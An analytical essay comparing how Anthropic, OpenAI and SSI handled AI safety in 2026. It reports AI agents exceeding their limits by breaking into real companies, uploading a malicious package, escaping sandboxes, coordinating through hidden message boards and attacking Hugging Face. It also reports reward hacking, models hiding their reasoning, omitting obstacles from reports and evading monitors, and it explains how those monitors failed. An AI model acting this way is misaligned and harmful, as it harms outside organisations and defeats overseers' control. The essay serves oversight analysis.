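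Critics read the change as part of a general retreat. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. They called this a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its change. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, accused companies of now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

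Russell's description is too harsh, because the policy still commits Anthropic to assess the risks and publish its findings. But the change fails the conflict test, because the new condition excuses Anthropic from pausing when it would lose the most by doing so.

### Break-ins during safety tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. An outside partner had built the tests, which were capture-the-flag exercises in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had also switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products.

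Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, then found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

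In one of the other two incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the other, an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. It withdrew that explanation a few weeks later, after its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence shown to them. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise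 that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue and was willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company said it should not have used what a model wrote to make strong claims about what the model believed. It volunteered this correction, though it was damaging for a company that sells alignment, and published the full transcript so that others could check the analysis.

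Its record on detection is worse. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, points out in a letter that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then, one of the break-ins had gone unnoticed for about three months. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed some. While staff were collecting material for METR to review in August, they found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

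A competitor's confession led Anthropic to discover three of the incidents, and preparing for an outside inspection led it to the fourth. This is quite strong evidence that outside checking is useful, since it exposed a problem before the inspectors began work.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not shown that its models were this badly misaligned. None of its tests had combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When its researchers later built such a test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Before doing harm, the newer models always wrote that the environment was simulated, which it was, so their result may not carry over to the real world.

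The researchers also checked whether their monitoring systems would have caught the break-ins. Monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic gave it access to transcripts from outside the periods in question and allowed employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must approve an extension, though Anthropic says METR can have as long as it needs.

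### What Anthropic paused, and why

After the July disclosures, Anthropic stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises and is scored, for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed out of use until staff could review them or install a better monitor.

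Anthropic also wrote rules for its testing partners. Before a test, partners should check that the task has a solution and have the model try to escape from its isolated computer, under close supervision and with no internet connection. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model told that it has no access may conclude that anything it reaches is fake. During the test, a monitor must watch the model and end the exercise if the model breaks those limits.

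Anthropic made more revealing decisions earlier in the year. In February, researchers noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and restarted from a point before the behavior appeared. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month because staff were creating environments faster than anyone could vet them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. Its review of the environments flagged more than a tenth of them for problems such as exploitable scoring or broken tasks.

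In the same period, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining or reinforcement learning to security and safeguards.

Some of these measures are better evidence of the company's priorities than others. Committing engineers and delaying features put Anthropic at some disadvantage in a fierce market, but the main purpose was security, which protects the company's most valuable property. Repairing bad training environments helps alignment and also produces a model that is better at programming, so a company with no interest in safety might have done some of it. The pauses in August came after a public embarrassment. The February decision is more convincing, because no outsider knew about the problem and the researchers acted on subtle signs of misbehaviour,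 although it set Anthropic back only three days.

Some evidence suggests that the April work was worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments and tested it in simulations based on the summer's break-ins. The model attacked simulated outside systems, while the company's ordinary models did not misbehave as much. Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings, which kept flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. It suspects that such flaws contributed to the real incidents.

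### Who controls the company

A voluntary pledge lasts only as long as the people in charge want to keep it, so it matters who can replace them. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to help it balance profit against its public purpose. The stock-market listing also gave the founders a special share. Anthropic describes five classes of stock in its prospectus:

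| Class | Who holds it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the total |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the minority of directors the Trust does not choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
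| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners | No vote in most cases |

Suppose the founders want to release a model and the trustees think it is unsafe. The trustees cannot order the company to stop, but they can replace the directors they have elected. The new directors would form a majority of the board and could delay the release or dismiss the chief executive. The founders could not use their 50.1 percent to block this, because it does not cover the directors that the Trust elects. Public shareholders could not intervene on either side.

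But Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. On their own, the founders control everything else that shareholders vote on. According to the Los Angeles Times, one of the less clear parts of the arrangement is what would happen if the trustees tried to act because they had decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety.

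In a serious conflict, the employees could decide the outcome. Many joined because of Anthropic's reputation for responsibility, which should make them sympathetic to a safety objection. But many also own shares, and a long delay could reduce their value. The trustees know this, and might hesitate to start a conflict that the employees could decide against them.

Anthropic says the trustees' expertise covers AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks well suited to governing a company but not set up to judge AI safety. If he is right, the Trust might be more likely to prevent a scandal than to stop a training run.

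Founder control ends about three years after fewer than three co-founders remain at the company, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to be in charge from then on. Until then, the structure prevents investors from voting out managers who delay a product, a danger that critics emphasise. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay its staff. The structure also does little to protect the mission from the founders.

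### The call to slow down

Anthropic published its correction to the July account in September 2026. The following week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned, saying that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Giving up that money makes his sincerity hard to doubt, but his statement was about the whole industry and is not evidence of a particular broken promise. It again raises the founders' original question of whether someone who fears the technology should help build it.

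In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about a slowdown, which he had thought made little sense in 2023. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. He feared that in six to twelve months, a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

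Amodei proposed three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unconditionally. Nolan (2026) describes the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators are to verify that the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

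This was a serious commitment to openness, but Anthropic did not agree to slow down on its own until 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could grow. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and held back the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improved.

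*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, criticizes Anthropic. It argues that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to proceed, and which research counts as safety rather than capability research. In October, it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its prospectus. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models ten days before the listing.

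These objections are fair, though the author accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could also confirm the dates if Anthropic gives them the records and lets them report what they find. The size of the sacrifice is a harder problem, since Lifland estimates the effect on overall progress at only two or three days.

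Anthropic's delay of Mythos is a better example of accepting a loss. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". No rule required it to wait that long, and its competitors were catching up. But it waited because of the model's hacking abilities, so the delay, like its limits on military use, shows that Anthropic will accept losses to prevent misuse, while for alignment it has given up days or weeks.

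### How reviewers compare the developers

The Future of Life Institute's index is the newest broad comparison of developers' safety practices. Its staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used absolute standards, so every company could have failed. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. These are the results from July 2026, with three of the six areas:

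| Developer | Overall | Score | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
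| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

Anthropic came first, as in the previous edition. The reviewers praised its tests for scheming and its openness about how it instructs its models, but criticised its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed civilians. Amodei has said he does not know how the military used Claude in that case.

The grades have several weaknesses. The institute depends on what companies disclose and cannot verify most of it, so a secretive company and a careless one can look the same. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, not all of them graded every area, and their individual grades are confidential. Some indicators also reflect the institute's view of good policy, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A person could oppose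 that prohibition and still run a careful lab.

The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026. The reviewers had not seen the break-ins, the August Risk Report or the promise of embedded evaluators, which could have raised or lowered Anthropic's grade. They had not seen the prospectus either. Anthropic's largest lead over OpenAI, a full grade, was in governance, but the experts gave it a B there before the company published the details of the founders' controlling share.

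The last column of the table is the most relevant for a buyer or donor who cares about alignment. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of its own models, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers gave Anthropic a D+ in this column, the same grade they gave OpenAI.

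## OpenAI: safety research inside a larger developer

OpenAI, which got the same D+ as Anthropic, began as something close to a safety-branded lab. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity without having to earn a return. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival, and to help it, if that rival came close to building human-level AI first. But training large models cost more than donors would give, and in 2019 the nonprofit set up a commercial arm to take investors' money. The nonprofit's board kept the power to dismiss the chief executive and used it on Altman in November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. OpenAI had in practice become a general developer whose safety researchers compete with its other teams for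 chips, so its record helps show whether safety research needs a company built around it.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team gave itself four years to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. It planned to build a system about as good at alignment research as a person, test it thoroughly and let it do much of the remaining work. The Anthropic agents that trained known faults out of small models in 2026 are an early version of this idea.

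OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", to use over the four years. The amount was fixed, so the team's share would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and 1,000 in 2027. A team with 20 units would go from 20 percent of the total to 2 percent. If the 20 units had to last all four years, the team would get 5 a year, or 0.5 percent of the total in 2027.

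Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, that the team never came close to getting 20 percent. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Nobody had told the team how the 20 percent would be counted, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while providing very little until the fourth year. OpenAI did not publish a figure that would confirm or refute the report.

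Leike supported part of their account under his own name. He resigned in May 2024, within hours of Sutskever, who later founded SSI. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In his view, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that week, less than a year after the pledge, and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

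OpenAI continued to do serious alignment research without the team. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a weaker model could read a stronger model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and catch it cheating. When they penalised the stronger model for thinking about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. This is why Anthropic was worried to find that some of its training runs had scored the reasoning of the model being trained. OpenAI also studied deceptive models with Apollo Research, but no group at the company still had a publicly promised share of its computing power.

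### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The team's main paper was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues. People aligning very capable systems will have to train models whose work they cannot fully judge, and the paper studies this basic difficulty. Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human teacher and a large one in place of the superhuman student.

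They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. Then they trained the large model on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. If the student only imitated its teacher, it would repeat the teacher's mistakes. The researchers measured how far it got beyond them with the performance gap recovered:

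PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the copy with correct answers 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

When a model at about the level of GPT-2, from 2019, taught GPT-4 a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. The student already knew a lot from pretraining, and even poor labels told it which of its abilities to use. A change to the training raised the figure to nearly 80 percent. Training normally reduces a student's disagreement with its labels, but the researchers had it reduce a mixture:

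(1 − α) × disagreement with the teacher + α × disagreement with the student's own best guess

The larger α is, the more freely the student can keep an answer it is confident about when the teacher contradicts it.

Results were much worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This is discouraging because developers use such predictions to train their assistants.

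Burns and colleagues also point out that the experiment may be easier than the real problem. A future model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be very good at imitating human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had little training in imitating GPT-2's. GPT-4's pretraining data also included many examples of people doing these tasks well, and nobody can provide such examples of superhuman work. Because the experiment measures correct answers, it provides little evidence about a student model that could give the right answer but deliberately withholds it.

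The team could run the full experiment only because OpenAI let it train a family of models up to GPT-4. The team also released code so that others could repeat the method on smaller open models. The research therefore needed a frontier lab, but not necessarily one that markets itself on safety.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that limit what the agents can reach. In 2026 many of these had no internet access, but agents could fetch software from a shared internal store called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

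According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the store as a message board, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents overloaded the store. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, although the managers handling the problem did not yet understand that the agents had been working together.

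On 8 July the agents rebuilt their message board by writing messages into the names of folders. They got back onto the internet and found 14 of Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Redwood Research, whose staff joined METR's in an independent investigation, estimates that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

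OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the causes in detail. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. Most had already found the secret by cheating, but they had read online that the test also checks how an agent found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version did not include this check, and the attack did not raise their scores. In their reasoning, the agents described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", but they went ahead with it.

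This was a failure of alignment as well as security. During a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents searched more and more often for hidden files and ways around their limits, and training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI had described the same basic fault, known as reward hacking, in 2016, when an agent in a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Ten years later, research had not eliminated it from OpenAI's own training. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems in 2026, so building a company around safety did not prevent such break-ins either.

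The missed warnings are harder to excuse. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' reasoning but had not applied it to every test, concentrating instead on its main training runs and the models its staff used.

### The pauses in August and September

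After the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, and reviewed each use before allowing it to restart. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

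The attack was only one of the reasons. OpenAI also suspected that Astra, its next model, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding it. It confirmed this in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, two days before it began releasing the model.

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. The percentage matches the Superalignment pledge, but it is a share of a smaller total, and it is used for catching misbehaviour rather than for research on preventing it.

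On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The new system's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, as Business Today reports in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

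OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public did not know training had restarted until OpenAI announced it on 23 October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet, but no easy way to do so undetected by the monitors. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

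OpenAI also ran the new monitoring on recordings of the July attack. The system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test because OpenAI already knew what to look for, so the quick alert in September is better evidence. But METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found further weaknesses during a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

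### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was allowed to do. OpenAI later confirmed that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Also on 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

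OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 is probably the clearest case of either company giving up a release over alignment. Anthropic delayed Mythos to prevent misuse, whereas OpenAI was worried about what GPT-6.1 might do without being asked.

The sacrifice was limited, though. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Exame reports in *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), so customers got a newer model at most seven weeks after the planned release of the old one. They can't easily tell whether the fault has gone, because the passages of the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not with the one OpenAI shelved. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often left known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests it was also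 better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi thinks that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become less reliable as models learn to recognise them. He accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage when they see both the reasoning and the actions.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on future systems and proposed that the first safety threshold focus on whether people can still monitor a model, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). This criterion is sensible, but OpenAI had just released a model that was in some ways harder to monitor than its predecessor.

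### Three dismissals and four evaluators

OpenAI gave outsiders unusually good access after the July attack. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked at its offices for a total of six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

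In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Balesni says his superiors accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. The third, Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting and had asked the company to remove.

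OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on sensitive information, and denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may make remaining staff more careful about what they tell evaluators, who rely on employees to explain what they are examining.

The three fired employees feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR, KJZZ reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), but in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The four can receive source code, training data and unfinished models when an assessment requires them. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes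 the move to political pressure. California had just sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that the state says showed a loss of control, and OpenAI linked the agreements to the AI safety accord it had signed at the White House.

### Restraint before and after July 2026

OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 show that a general developer can make large sacrifices for safety. It stopped training twice, accepted high running costs for monitoring and withheld a model. Its own monitors and tests found the problems that led to the September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1. OpenAI also says it paused internal access to a model built to work for very long periods, after staff saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It says the September pause hurt its competitive position, although it has not given a figure.

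But most of this came after a public failure. OpenAI had been able to read its agents' reasoning for more than a year, and some of its staff had seen the message board in May, but it did not extend monitoring to every test with tools until after its agents had attacked another company. The press and lawmakers were watching from then on, so its later decisions are weak evidence of what it would do without that scrutiny. Its treatment of the Superalignment team is better evidence, because no public scandal forced OpenAI to support the team. By Leike's account, the team ran short of computing power.

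Anthropic's record is not clearly better in this respect. It searched its own transcripts for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed the July attack. The two companies may differ more in how they treat research that will not be useful for years. After a break-in, everyone at a company can see why it needs better monitoring, but few departments want to give up chips for a team that studies models nobody has built yet. Anthropic does not disclose how much computing power it gives such research, so outsiders cannot tell whether it protects that work better than OpenAI did. Leike's move does give some support to the argument made by Anthropic's founders, because after he lost the dispute over priorities at OpenAI, he could continue his work at another company with its own frontier models.

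## Safe Superintelligence: a lab without a commercial product line

Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, whereas Leike had joined another developer. Sutskever's Superalignment team had reportedly struggled to get chips at OpenAI, which also had products to run. SSI's researchers would not have to compete with products for chips, because the company would sell nothing until the research had succeeded.

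### The bargain of June 2024

According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever said he would not build products on the way to superintelligence, which ruled out a competitor to ChatGPT. Fortune (2024) quotes the founders' promise of "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". They also promised that their business model would keep safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*.

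This is an unusual deal for investors. They pay for everything, have no sales figures to judge progress by, and earn a return only if SSI eventually builds something valuable. This arrangement spares SSI many of the pressures that critics worry about at Anthropic. For example, it won't lose customers if a release is late. But it still has to persuade investors to fund the next stage, so it depends heavily on their patience.

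Sutskever said he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to "trust and safety", the usual name for content moderation teams at internet companies. SSI therefore promises the alignment of very capable systems, the kind of safety that is hardest for a buyer to judge. On its website, SSI said it would advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", but it did not explain how anyone would measure this.

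### From $1 billion to the Nvidia deal

SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its founding, at a valuation of $5 billion. According to the encyclopedia article *Safe Superintelligence*, the investment firm Greenoaks led a round in March 2025 that valued SSI at $30 billion, when it had about 20 employees and no revenue. By April, SSI had raised another $2 billion and its reported valuation was $32 billion, or about $1.6 billion per employee. Google Cloud agreed that month to supply it with AI chips.

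Meta then tried to buy the company, and Sutskever refused. Gross, who was chief executive, left for Meta in July 2025, and Sutskever now runs SSI. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published in November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why a co-founder would leave if the research was going well. Sutskever answered that he had turned down Meta's offer and Gross had in a sense accepted it, which gave Gross a lot of money he could use soon. He added that Gross was the only person from SSI to join Meta.

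Sutskever could presumably have become very rich at once by accepting Meta's offer, so his refusal is good evidence that he wanted SSI to stay independent. It is weaker evidence that safety was his reason, because a founder who simply expected the company to become far more valuable would also have refused.

The largest investment came from Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would give the lab access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. This would increase SSI's computing power "by an order of magnitude", or about tenfold. The announcement does not include the sum invested, SSI's existing computing power or a date for the increase.

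Bloomberg valued Nvidia's deal with SSI at multiple billions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), and The Economist put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion. Reports of SSI's total funding differ. Globes gives $7 billion, SiliconANGLE more than $7 billion, and Singh, citing The Economist, $8 billion. The $8 billion total fits best with the reported $5 billion investment, because Sutskever told Patel that SSI had raised $3 billion before Nvidia invested.

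Globes expects SSI to spend Nvidia's money on Nvidia processors, much as Anthropic spent some of its investors' money on their cloud services. That would leave SSI with less freedom than the headline sum suggests, although it would need many chips anyway.

SSI has little else to spend the money on. It had just over 50 employees in August 2026, so $8 billion comes to about $160 million per employee, as much as the alignment organisation Resolution has for its whole staff. Even if each employee cost $4 million a year, SSI would spend only about $200 million a year on staff.

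### Can a lab without products match its rivals' research?

Patel asked Sutskever how SSI could tell which of its ideas would work at scale without the computing power of its larger rivals. Sutskever replied that the difference was smaller than it looked. Other companies raise more, he said, but they use much of their computing power for inference, or running finished models for customers. They also need engineers and salespeople, and some of their researchers work on product features. This leaves them with a research budget much closer to SSI's.

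He also argued that researchers don't need the largest computer in the world to show that a new idea works. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system he helped build, used two graphics chips. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, used at most 64 chips from 2017 in any one experiment, which Sutskever compares to about two of today's chips.

Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. That was more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that a large company divides the money among many projects and different kinds of data, such as text and images, so each project gets less.

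His answer can be tested with some arithmetic. Suppose a rival spends R a year on computing power for research, uses a fraction f of it for product features, and divides the rest equally among k projects. Each project then gets

R(1 − f)/k

SSI has F dollars, which must last Y years. If it puts everything into one project, it matches the rival's typical project when

k = R(1 − f)Y/F

The table shows how many projects the rival would need. For 2025 it uses $5.5 billion, the middle of Patel's range for OpenAI. For 2026 it uses Anthropic's spending on training, research and its own use of Claude, which was at least $5.93 billion in the first half of the year, or about $11.9 billion at an annual rate. Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, so the table uses both ends of that range.

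| SSI's total funding | Years it must last | SSI's spending per year | Rival's spending per year | Projects needed if the rival does no product work | Projects needed if half is product work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion (2025) | 5 | $600 million | $5.5 billion | 9 | 5 |
| $3 billion (2025) | 20 | $150 million | $5.5 billion | 37 | 18 |
| $8 billion (2026) | 5 | $1.6 billion | $11.9 billion | 7 | 4 |
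| $8 billion (2026) | 20 | $400 million | $11.9 billion | 30 | 15 |

Sutskever's claim looks reasonable in the five-year rows, since a company with text, image, coding and safety research could easily have seven separate projects. But the calculation favors SSI because it assumes SSI has spent none of its money and pursues only one idea, whereas Patel imagined it with 50. If SSI tested even five ideas at similar scale, a rival would need about 37 projects for the 2026 five-year comparison to be equal.

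Anthropic's accounts also weaken the first step of the argument. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, well under half of what it spent on training, research and its own use. Inference therefore does not explain most of the gap, at least at Anthropic. A large rival can also concentrate its budget on one idea if it starts to look promising, while SSI cannot suddenly spend ten times as much.

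SSI also has no customers to replace the money. When Patel asked how the company would earn any, Sutskever said that it was concentrating on research and that the answer would "reveal itself". OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including pay in shares, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. Most of that loss may have little to do with research, but investors still let OpenAI lose more in three months than SSI is reported to have raised in two years.

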